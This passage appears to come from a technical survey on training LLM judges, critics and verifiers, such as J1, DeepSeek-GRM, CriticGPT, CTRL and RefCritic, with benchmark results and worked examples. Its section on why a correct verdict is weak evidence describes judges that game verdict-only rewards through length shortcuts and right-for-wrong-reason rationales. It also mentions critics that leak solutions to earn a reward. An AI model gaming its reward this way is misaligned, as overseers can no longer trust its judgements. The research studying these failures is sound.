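The last row of the table comes from a method that needs no human-written rationales. It adapts the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a way of training a model on its own successful reasoning. The judge writes several rationales for each pair, a program keeps those that end in the correct verdict, and the judge trains on them. The improved judge can then repeat the cycle.

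Training the judge to imitate only the successful rationales gave 67.4% accuracy on UltraFeedback, no better than the untrained judge. Mahan and colleagues got better results by also using the failures. They matched a rationale that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong verdict on the same pair of responses, then trained with DPO to make the first more likely and the second less likely. Accuracy rose to 73.9% on UltraFeedback and 81.9% on RewardBench. A plausible reason is that the judge already wrote the successful rationales fairly often, so copying them changed little, whereas the contrast trained it to avoid arguments that led to wrong verdicts.

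In one example, a user asks for the names of two ocean species. Response A gives a dolphin and a shark, and response B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge preferred B because it was more detailed. The DPO-trained judge also found A less detailed, but chose it because the user had asked for two.

The improvement did not extend everywhere. On RewardBench pairs outside reasoning, the judge trained on UltraInteract fell to 75.0%, from 78.0% without training.

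Training a judge on a stronger model's rationales can make it worse. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4's rationales scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback, below the untrained judge. When GPT-4 supplied only the first round and the judge then trained on two rounds of its own rationales, it scored 71.7%. Mahan and colleagues conclude that training the judge on its own rationales can make a meaningful difference. But more rounds don't always help. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama supplied the initial rationales, RewardBench accuracy fell from 77.1% to 63.4% over three rounds.

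Later work has nevertheless made borrowed rationales pay. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write several judgements for each example and kept the correct ones as training data for smaller models. They also added a loss on the verdict token, which would otherwise count as one token among the hundreds in a rationale:

loss = max(0, γ − log p(right verdict) + log p(wrong verdict)).

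With γ = 1, and probabilities of 0.6 for the right verdict and 0.3 for the wrong one, the loss is 0.31. It reaches zero once the right verdict is about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one. The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 72.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it started from.

Training a model to judge can also damage its other abilities. In the same comparison, another judge built on Qwen2.5-7B scored 44% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, while the original chatbot scored 73%. CompassJudger-2 kept its score by mixing ordinary instruction data into the training. Liu and colleagues found that such data also helps with judging. When they removed it from their supervised stage, average accuracy fell from 68.8% to 63.3%.

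### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

In the recipes above, a program filters a fixed batch of rationales and the judge trains on the ones that pass. Reinforcement learning repeats this continuously, so the judge learns from rationales its current version wrote. For each pair, the judge samples a group of rationales and verdicts, and a rule gives 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then makes the outputs with correct verdicts more likely.

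Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, did this without any human preference labels. They built 22,000 pairs whose better member they knew in advance:

- For 17,000 user requests from a chat collection called WildChat, a language model altered the request slightly and answered the altered version. That answer became the worse response to the original request.
- For 5,000 competition mathematics problems, the worse response was a solution with the wrong final answer.

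The order of the responses can sway a pairwise verdict, so J1 trains its judge on every pair in both orders and gives one of the rewards only if the judge is right both times. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise version from the same pairs. It scores each response alone from 0 to 10 and is rewarded if the better response gets the higher score, so the training data doesn't need a correct score for each response.

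On JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs in which a verdict counts only if it is right in both orders, J1's reinforcement learning raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 32.3% to 42.0% and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama from 48.6% to 60.0%. Independent random guesses would score 25%. Another judge, EvalPlanner, learned from the same training pairs as J1 through two rounds of DPO. At 70 billion parameters, EvalPlanner trailed J1 by 1.7 points on PPE, a large benchmark described below, and led by half a point on RewardBench. At 8 billion parameters, EvalPlanner scored 54.1% on PPE, slightly below the untrained model's 55.5%, while J1 reached 59.8%. The evidence for reinforcement learning over DPO is therefore stronger for the small model than for the large one.

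One part of PPE tests whether a judge can identify correct answers, and the other contains more than 10,000 choices people made between chatbot responses. The larger J1 improved from 65.7% to 72.9% on the first part, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on the second. Training on constructed pairs seems to have made it better at detecting wrong responses, but very little better at predicting which of two acceptable responses people prefer.

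RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Model (RRM), two other judges from 2025, also reason before they choose and are trained on whether the choice is correct. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested both on seven benchmarks. The 32-billion-parameter versions averaged 70.4% and 70.1%, against 66.7% for their base model. At 7 billion parameters, RM-R1 averaged 57.6% and RRM 58.9%, against 52.1% for the base model. The ranking depends on the test. On RM-Bench, which checks whether a judge notices small errors and ignores style, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 83.9% for a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 and 73.1% for RRM.

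### DeepSeek-GRM, step by step

Liu and colleagues built DeepSeek-GRM to judge any number of responses to any kind of request. The model writes criteria before it judges, and it learns through training which criteria are worth writing.

1. The model reads the request and the responses and writes its own principles. For "explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old", these might be scientific accuracy and simple vocabulary.
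2. It writes a critique that applies the principles to each response.
3. It gives each response a whole-number grade from 1 to 10, which a script extracts.
4. The system shuffles the responses and repeats these steps, up to 32 times. Different samples may use different principles.
5. A second model, the *meta reward model*, scores each sampled judgement for how likely it is to be correct. The system keeps the better half and adds up the grades.

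Suppose four samples grade responses A and B as 7 and 5, 6 and 8, 8 and 6, and 3 and 9. The totals are 24 for A and 28 for B, so B wins, largely because of the last sample. If the meta reward model keeps only the first and third samples, the totals become 15 and 11, and A wins. This model has a scalar head and is trained on past judgements marked correct or incorrect. A second verifier can similarly check a proof verifier by testing whether the faults it reports are real.

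DeepSeek-GRM is trained in two stages. In the first, the model samples judgements for each request and trains on the correct ones, leaving out requests it always gets right. Some requests are so hard that it never finds the best response, so Liu and colleagues also sampled judgements with the answer in the prompt. They noticed that the model then sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. The second stage uses GRPO, with a reward of +1 if the best response gets the highest grade and −1 otherwise. When there is only one response to judge, its grade must match the label exactly to earn the +1.

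The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, the two parts of PPE and RMB, another preference benchmark. All rows use Gemma-2-27B as the base.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| General instruction training only | 66.1% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 68.7% |
| Training on filtered judgements | 68.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 69.9% |
| One randomly sampled judgement | 67.9% |
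| Sum of 32 judgements | 71.0% |
| Sum of the 16 that the meta reward model prefers | 72.8% |

The first four rows use the model's most likely text at each step. Liu and colleagues report that sampling and filtering add 4.9 points over the single random sample. The gain is 2.9 points over the most likely judgement, which takes the same compute as the random sample. That was enough to pass GPT-4o, which scored 71.3%. Removing the principles lowered accuracy by about as much, from 69.9% to 67.5%.

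A scalar reward model with the same base as DeepSeek-GRM averaged 68.6%. On the part of PPE with checkable answers, the scalar model scored 66.7%, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8%, or 63.2% with all 32 samples and the filter. So even with sampling and filtering, the generative judge was worse than the scalar model at recognising correct answers. DeepSeek-GRM's overall advantage came from RewardBench and RMB.

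### Why a correct verdict is weak evidence

J1, RM-R1, RRM and DeepSeek-GRM are all trained with rewards based on their final choice or grades. Rewarding only the final answer works tolerably well in mathematics because a bad argument rarely produces the right number, but a model choosing between two responses will pick the right one half the time even if its rationale is bad.

Suppose a judge finds the real difference between two responses in 40% of its samples and guesses in the rest. Half of the guesses are right, so the judge is right in 40% + 30% = 70% of samples. The rationales behind the lucky guesses are worthless, and they make up 30/70, or about 43%, of those rewarded. If a guess were right only 1% of the time, as it might be with a numerical answer, the share would be about 1.5%.

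Guessing alone would only slow training down, because a sound rationale still earns more reward on average. Shortcuts are more dangerous. If the longer response is better in 70% of the training pairs, a judge that always picks the longer one and writes "B is more detailed" will be right 70% of the time without checking anything. J1 requires the judge to be right with the responses in both orders, which cuts the success rate of pure guessing from a half to a quarter. This does not stop the shortcut, because swapping the responses doesn't change which is longer.

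*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often judges reached the correct verdict on HelpSteer3 but gave a critique that did not match the human one. This happened in 26% of correct verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. These figures may overstate the problem, since a judge can name a real fault that the annotator did not mention.

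Wang and colleagues give an example of the same failure. A user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Response A exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both correctly chose response B. o3 gave three of the four reasons that a human expert had given, including the broken limit. o3-mini gave none of them, and instead praised B for its emoji and for a heading that claimed the advertisements were under 100 characters. Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons, although the term usually refers to a model pretending to share its developers' goals.

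During training that rewarded only the verdict, the share of the judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Agreement with human reasons fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3, even though the judge kept getting better at choosing between responses. Training had removed some of the careful checking that the judge did before.

### Rewarding the rationale as well

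Three works from 2026 address this by comparing the judge's reasons with reasons that people wrote. All three use the comments in HelpSteer3 and reward good reasons only if the verdict is also correct.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 split each human comment into separate reasons. During training, another language model matches these one to one with the judge's list, so that a single vague reason cannot count several times. The reward is

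R = R_verdict × (1/H) Σ P@k, summed over the positions k of matched reasons,

where R_verdict is 1 or 0, H is the number of human reasons and P@k is the share of matches among the first k reasons. If a person gave four reasons and the judge matches two of them in first and third place, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. With the same matches in second and fifth place it is (1/2 + 2/5)/4 = 0.23, so the judge gains by putting important reasons first. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own rationale.

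*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* addresses the lack of human critiques in most preference datasets. The judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if its critique's agreement with the main points of the human critique exceeds 0.5. A scalar model learns to predict this reward from pairs with human critiques, then estimates the bonus for pairs without them. Its predictions get worse as the judge's writing changes, so it has to keep training alongside the judge. Giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques did worse than never giving it.

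The same work tested whether a strong model can tell if a critique is good, using 49 hand-labelled critiques. GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time on its own and 86% of the time when it compared the main points with a human critique. The sample is small, but the gap is large.

*EnGRICH* also uses a helper model, but this one writes a checklist of points that a good critique of the two responses should cover. A second component marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, and the bonus is proportional to

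q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e),

where m, u and e are the numbers of points with each mark. Three matched points, one missing and one incorrect give 6/9, or 0.67. The checklist has another use. If every verdict in a GRPO group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the judge learns nothing from that pair. *EnGRICH* then shows the judge which points one of its critiques missed or got wrong, without revealing the right verdict, and asks for another attempt. If that attempt succeeds, it replaces the failed one and the group has something to learn from.

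| Work | Training data | Base model | Verdict reward only | With rationale reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | HelpSteer3, with comments | Qwen3-14B | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| | | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | 164,000 pairs, some with comments | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| *EnGRICH* | 60,000 pairs, 12,000 with comments | Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 69.2% |
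| | | Gemma3-12B | 67.4% | 70.3% |

Each paper averages over its own set of benchmarks, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports an average of 64.8% for its judge, but this matches the average of only six of its seven benchmarks. The average of all seven is 63.4%.

The two earlier methods did much worse when *EnGRICH* reran them. On both of its base models, they scored within a point of training on verdicts alone, and on Gemma3-12B both scored slightly below it. These results make the size of the benefit uncertain, but they do not refute the original results, because they come from a competitor using different base models, and the method of Wang and colleagues could use only the 12,000 commented pairs.

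*EnGRICH*'s gain also depends heavily on the pairs without comments. When only commented pairs received rationale supervision, the Gemma judge averaged 67.4%, the same as with no rationale reward. When the checklist writer stopped learning after its initial training, the average was 66.7%. A checklist writer that has learnt only from the available comments may be too unreliable to guide a judge on other kinds of request.

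All three also report that training with their judges produces better policies. Wang and colleagues' chatbot scored 69.1% on creative writing tasks when trained with their judge and 62.0% when trained with the verdict-only judge. On hard general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Training with *EnGRICH*'s judge raised a policy's IFEval score from 84.8% to 87.1%, while training with the verdict-only judge lowered it to 83.7%.

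### Where the labels come from

Every recipe apart from plain prompting needs to know which response is better, and the judge learns the mistakes of whoever or whatever decided.

| Recipe | Source of the labels | Errors the judge can inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues, on UltraFeedback | A language model's ratings | That model's tastes, such as a liking for detail |
| *CompassJudger-2* | People, known benchmark answers, and a larger model for questions of style | A mixture that varies with the kind of request |
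| J1 | Pairs built so that one response is off target or has a wrong answer | Blindness to differences between two acceptable responses |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Existing preference datasets and graded responses | Whatever those datasets get wrong |
| Rationale supervision | Human choices and comments, which a language model splits or matches | Faults the annotator overlooked, and wrong matches |

Checkable answers give the cleanest labels, but they exist only for some tasks, and a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Other tasks rely on human labels, and annotators agree only moderately, as described earlier. A wrong label does more harm in these training methods than losing one example, because the filter discards sound rationales for the mislabeled pair and keeps those that argue for the worse response, and reinforcement learning makes such arguments more likely.

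A benchmark can hide these errors if its labels come from the same source as the judge's training labels. Mahan and colleagues report 73.9% agreement with the labels on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, but the same labeller also supplied the training data, so a mistake the judge has copied counts as a correct answer. *CompassJudger-2* introduces a benchmark that treats the majority verdict of three language models as correct, so any bias the three share becomes part of the answer key.

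## What does a critic add when it explains what is wrong?

So far, a judge's written reasons have mattered because they might improve its verdict. Some readers also use a critic's text directly, and they need different things from it.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs, commented that this is insecure because someone could give another directory a similar name or use a symbolic link (a file that points to a different location). It suggested comparing the two paths with the function commonpath.

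A human labeler rating ChatGPT's answer needs a claim that is easy to check. The path "/safedir-old/passwords.txt" starts with the right characters but lies in a different directory, so the labeler can confirm the flaw in a minute and give the answer a low rating. The suggested fix hardly matters for the rating.

A policy that has to revise the code depends on the critic's suggested fix. Here, following the suggestion literally would fix only one of the two vulnerabilities. Using commonpath would block the similarly named directory but not the symbolic link, because the code never looks up where a link leads.

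A reward model that reads the critique before scoring, as the hybrid CLoud does, needs critiques that indicate how serious a flaw is. A security hole should lower an answer's score more than a badly chosen variable name. The model also needs critiques like those it was trained on, since CLoud's accuracy fell when the critiques came from a different writer.

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write critiques for human labelers. The task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. One summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting is a video game (the king was Steve from Minecraft). The same model learnt to write summaries, critiques and corrections by imitating human examples, so any knowledge available to the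 summariser should also be available to the critic.

In the main experiment, labelers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone and others saw up to eight critiques from the model. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. For summaries that the model had written, the share with at least one reported flaw rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

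These labelers might have accepted whatever the model suggested, especially as they edited only 15% of the suggestions they used. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labelers' critiques. The model's critiques therefore helped labelers find real flaws, although the labelers still missed more than half of the planted ones.

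### Spotting a flaw and stating it

The same model could also answer "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a summary has a flaw. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether its critiques express everything that goes into this answer. They compared the two by letting each choose between two summaries of the same passage:

- The yes/no route keeps the summary with the lower probability of "Yes, it has a flaw".
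- The critique route has the model criticise both summaries. A person then rates how valid and severe each critique is, and the summary with the milder problem wins.

Suppose half of all summaries are good, and that choosing by the model's yes/no judgments picks a good one 62% of the time, while choosing by its critiques does so 57% of the time. The five-percentage-point difference then comes from something the model detects but leaves out of its critiques.

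Saunders and colleagues found that critiques did worse than the model's direct judgments for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, but better for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The gap for summaries was about as wide in large models as in small ones. They conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into critiques.

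Two features of the measurement make that conclusion less firm. The yes/no answer can draw on clues other than flaws. For instance, a model might recognise the style of a labeler whose summaries are often weak, without having a flaw to point to in this one. In the other direction, critiques get outside help, because a person (or a program, for the puzzles) discards invalid ones, while nobody corrects the yes/no answer. Still, the gap matters to the labeler, who can't act on a flaw the model detects but never mentions.

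### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, moved from summaries to code and from imitation to RLHF with CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family. Training required people to rank critiques reliably, which is hard if nobody knows what is wrong with the code, so for most of the data a person first inserted a bug.

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote, inserts a subtle bug and describes it. In one case the original code made n separate lists. The altered code made n references to a single list, so that a change to one would change them all.
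2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
3. The contractor ranks four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description. They also rate whether each critique caught the inserted bug, left out anything serious, invented problems or complained about trifles.
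4. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings, and PPO trains the critic to write critiques that score highly.

Raters agreed more often when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs did far worse, although GPT-4 rather than people judged that comparison.

On naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's code, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. On inserted bugs the figure was above 80%, and CriticGPT also caught many more of the bugs than the human contractors did. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and less because of gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, which suggests that some of CriticGPT's advantage comes from thoroughness.

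The natural errors came from answers in which a labeler had spotted a clear problem, so the 63% figure may not hold for errors that people tend to miss. The inserted bugs are harder to find, but they are not mistakes that a model made on its own.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did, though less often than a prompted ChatGPT. When contractors were given CriticGPT's critiques to edit, they often deleted comments and less often added any. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone, and contained fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT's own. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, which is consistent with the contractors mainly filtering the model's comments.

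In a further test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training examples that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the example again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second labeler rated "flawless" examples without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The critic can therefore direct attention to examples with serious problems, but the gap between 24% and 6% is larger than the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% comes only from examples that the critic had flagged.

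The critics were meant to produce better training labels and, through them, a better policy. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether the policy improved, a test they call expensive. They assume that catching more bugs will help, and warn that critics could also introduce consistent new biases into the labels.

### Real problems against invented ones

A critique with ten comments is more likely to include the real bug than one with two, and also more likely to include a false one. CriticGPT's developers control this balance with a search that runs after training, called Force Sampling Beam Search. It forces the model to quote passages of the code and comment on them, samples 28 times for each input, and picks the critique with the highest value of

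reward-model score + m × number of quoted passages.

Suppose the search adds m to a critique's reward-model score for each passage the critique quotes. Critique A quotes two passages and has a reward-model score of 1.0, while critique B quotes five and has a score of 0.4. With m = 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search returns A. With m = 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it returns B. Raising m gives longer critiques that find more real problems but also contain more false ones. A developer can change this balance without retraining the critic. The standard version of CriticGPT comments on four passages on average.

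Without the search, the trained critic made fewer false claims than ChatGPT on natural errors but could also miss more of the errors. The search improved the trade-off between false claims and missed errors. At the same level of comprehensiveness, the human–model teams made fewer false claims than the critic did at any setting of m.

McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance is best for RLHF. To find out, they would have to collect labels and train a policy separately for each setting. The best value presumably also depends on who uses the comments. A contractor who deletes false comments can tolerate a high m, but a policy that acts on every comment needs a lower one.

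### Rewarding the critic for the revision

If a program can check the answers, developers can train a critic without human ratings. The critic comments on an answer, a fixed policy revises the answer, and the critic earns a reward if the revision is right.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for programming problems with a method called CTRL. First, a model that can see the test results writes critiques, and the critic learns to imitate them without seeing the results. The critic is then trained with GRPO. It writes a group of critiques of the same program, the policy makes one revision from each, and a critique gets a reward of 1 if its revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

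The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, after one revision. The policy is the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, which is also the model CTRL's critic started from. The middle columns give percentages of all problems.

| Critic | Wrong became right | Right became wrong | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88% |
| The policy itself, untrained | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
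| Trained by imitation only | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| GPT-4o | 4.85% | 2.06% | 10.67% |
| CTRL | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

When the policy revised its programs using the imitation-trained critic's feedback, it broke 38% of those that had been correct (3.03 of the initial 7.88 percentage points). With CTRL, the critic trained with reinforcement learning, it broke 11%. Accuracy after revision was 3.4 points higher with CTRL, mostly because the policy broke fewer correct programs (2.2 points) and partly because it repaired more faulty ones (1.2 points).

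Xie and colleagues also tested how much an explanation adds to raw test results. The policy solved 8.97% of the problems when it revised its program from the raw results, and 11.76% when a model first turned those results into a critique. The results showed how the program had failed in both cases, so the gain of nearly three percentage points came from working out why it failed.

The policy scored 16.24% after five rounds with CTRL's critic and 9.21% after five rounds of self-critique. The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. One round with the critic raised the score from 30.5% to 33.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent problems, and from 77.8% to 78.8% on the easier MBPP+. The critic also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger policy, from 20.6% to 23.0% on CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o scored higher with critiques from the untrained Qwen model (35.4%) than with those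 from CTRL's critic (33.4%).

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a critic on about 10,000 filtered examples. It correctly judged solutions to AIME25, a hard school mathematics competition, 80.6% of the time, up from 51.8% before fine-tuning. Yet when the policy revised its solutions with the critic's help, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through poor reasoning, and its advice was vague or just restated the problem.

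The 80.6% may also be lower than what a critic would score by rejecting every solution. The policy gets about 86% of these problems wrong, so such a critic would score about 86% if the test solutions had the same error rate.

RefCritic therefore uses reinforcement learning with two rewards:

R = R_verdict + λ × R_revision.

R_verdict is 1 if the critic judges the solution correctly and 0 otherwise. R_revision is the share of the policy's eight revisions that reach the right answer, and it counts only if the solution was wrong and the critic rejected it. With λ = 1, a critic that rejects a wrong solution receives a reward of 1.375 if three of the eight revisions are right. It would receive 0 for accepting the same solution.

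Revisions take a lot of compute, so Tang and colleagues trained for 600 steps on the verdict alone and then for 300 with both rewards. Accuracy after revision on AIME25 was 18.5% after the first stage and 21.2% after the second. Part of this gain came from the extra training, since 300 more steps on the verdict alone raised accuracy to 19.6%. Rewarding useful advice added the other 1.6 points, and it added similar amounts on two other sets (1.3 and 2.1). With a stronger model, a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the second stage added 1.2 points on AIME25 and slightly lowered the other two scores. Training on the verdict probably improves the advice because the critic learns to check the solution properly. The weaker model's critiques grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during training.

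Rewarding a critic only for the success of the revision seems to be insufficient. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that critics trained this way do not learn to tell right answers from wrong ones well enough. Its method trains judgement first and then helpfulness, while keeping a reward for judgement, much as RefCritic does. A critic can also make the revision succeed by writing out the solution. Tang and colleagues screened such leaks out of their critic's initial training examples.

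Other variants change what counts as an improvement. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards the critic when a judge prefers the revised response to the original. This extends the idea to requests without a checkable answer but introduces the judge's biases. *ProCrit* (2026), which detects sarcasm in pairs of images and text, treats feedback that leads to no visible improvement as neutral, so the critic gains nothing from generic advice. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) trains the policy rather than the critic, using the policy's first answers and its critique-guided revisions together. Constitutional AI, an earlier method from Anthropic, also trains a policy on answers it has criticised and revised.

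### Grading a critique

These works measure the quality of a critique in three ways.

| Method | A good critique | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | Seems helpful to people | Style sways raters, and they may be unable to check an obscure claim |
| Known errors | Names the errors on a list | Real errors missing from the list earn nothing, and long critiques have an advantage |
| Corrected answer | Leads to a right revision | The result depends on the model that revises |

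Human ratings of critiques are about as unreliable as human ratings of answers. In Saunders and colleagues' data, labelers agreed on around 75% of comparisons in both cases.

Lists of known errors include CriticGPT's inserted bugs and ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a critic can't score well by rejecting everything. A critic that locates the error in 90% of the faulty solutions but accepts only 60% of the correct ones scores 72. RefCritic's two versions scored 68.0 and 77.1, although their training included no labels for which step was wrong. GPT-4o scored 61.9.

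RealCritic, a 2025 benchmark, scores a critique by the correction it leads to. This is the closest measure of how much a critique helps a policy revise its answer, but a strong policy may fix the answer whatever the critique says, and a weak one may fail even when the critique is excellent. A fair test therefore also needs revisions made without any critique, for comparison.

Choosing a critic by the accuracy of its verdicts can mean picking one that is less useful for revising solutions. In Tang and colleagues' experiment with the distilled DeepSeek model, fine-tuning raised the critic's accuracy from 71.5% to 78.9%, but solutions revised with its help were right slightly less often (51.4% of the time, compared with 52.1% before fine-tuning).

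### Is self-criticism better than another try?

A critic that is no better than the policy might only cause the policy to try again, and sampling more answers does that without a critic. A small calculation from Xie and colleagues helps to explain why experiments on this question conflict. If a is the share of answers that are right, k the probability that a right answer stays right after a revision, and f the probability that a wrong answer becomes right, then

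new accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × f.

One of their hypothetical critics has k = 0.7 and f = 0.15. It raises a policy that starts at 10% accuracy to 20.5%, but lowers one that starts at 80% to 59%. It helps only policies that start below f/(f + 1 − k), which is 33% here. In practice k and f change with the policy and the task, but the same critic can still help on hard problems and do harm on easy ones.

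Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) made the best-known case against self-criticism in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem, with 100 of each. In Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers to make 24, and in graph colouring, to colour connected points differently. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld was the same puzzle with misleading names. GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, a program that never makes mistakes checked the answers.

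| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Vote among 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |
| Program replies only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Program names the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| 15 fresh tries, program picks | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |

Self-critique made the results worse on three of the four tasks, mainly because GPT-4 was a poor verifier. In a separate test it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, so the loop continued after reaching correct answers. Its critiques also cited connections that did not exist in the graph.

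On the same three tasks, a precise error message from the program generally helped no more than the word "wrong". Fresh tries with no feedback did about as well, except in Game of 24. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. In Blocksworld, an important exception, naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh tries reached only 72%.

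The last row is a hard standard for self-critique because it relies on a perfect checker, which most tasks lack. Without one, the natural alternative is voting. Self-critique scored lower than voting on three tasks and 13 points higher on Blocksworld.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much larger gains on Blocksworld with no outside checker. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 89.5%. Besides asking whether the plan is right, their prompt lists each action's conditions and effects, and tells the model to go through the plan one action at a time, check the conditions and write down the resulting state. To pick up a block, for example, the hand has to be empty and nothing may lie on top of the block. Writing such a critique is close to running a checking program by hand.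 Taking a majority vote over five critiques brought the results close to those with a perfect checker.

These results contradict a general claim that language models can't criticise their own plans, but they come from tasks with explicit rules. The smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld, and scores on a hard set of delivery problems rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%.

Mathematics has no such list of permitted actions. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions to each problem, had the model criticise and revise each one four times, and took a vote among the results. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this solved 81.6% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 79.0% for a vote among eight unrevised solutions. On OlympiadBench, it solved 47.2% with revision and 39.5% without. With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on MATH500 rose from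 29.4% to 58.0%.

Both methods vote among eight answers, but the refined version generates 104 texts and the plain vote only eight, because each round of refinement consists of a rewrite, a critique and a correction. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique and kept the rest, Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6% on MATH500. The critique accounts for 2.4 points of the full method's 28.6-point gain, and repeated rewriting accounts for the rest. Across two models and five test sets, the critique added between 0 and 6.7 points, and the largest gain was equivalent to two problems in a set of 30.

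In 2022, Saunders and colleagues compared ways of getting a better summary with roughly equal compute. Revising a summary with the best of several critiques did about as well as choosing the best of eight new summaries. Choosing the best of eight revisions made without a critique may have done better than both.

The case for a critic is stronger when it has training that the policy lacks. CTRL's critic started from the same model as its policy and produced several times the gain of self-critique. Tang and colleagues also tested their 14-billion-parameter critic on larger reasoning models. With 32 solutions per problem, it raised the accuracy of QwQ-32B by 1.5 points over a plain vote, while QwQ's self-critique added about 0.4. That test used the critic's verdicts to remove solutions marked wrong before the vote, but did not use its explanations.

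## How does a verifier decide whether an answer is correct?

A verifier's verdict usually goes straight to a selector, a gate or an optimiser without review, whereas a person reading a critique can ignore a bad comment. The verifier's error rate depends heavily on what it can use to check the answer.

| The verifier sees | Question | Output | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A final answer and a reference answer | Are the two equivalent? | Yes or no | A program rejects a right answer in an unexpected form; a model accepts a wrong one |
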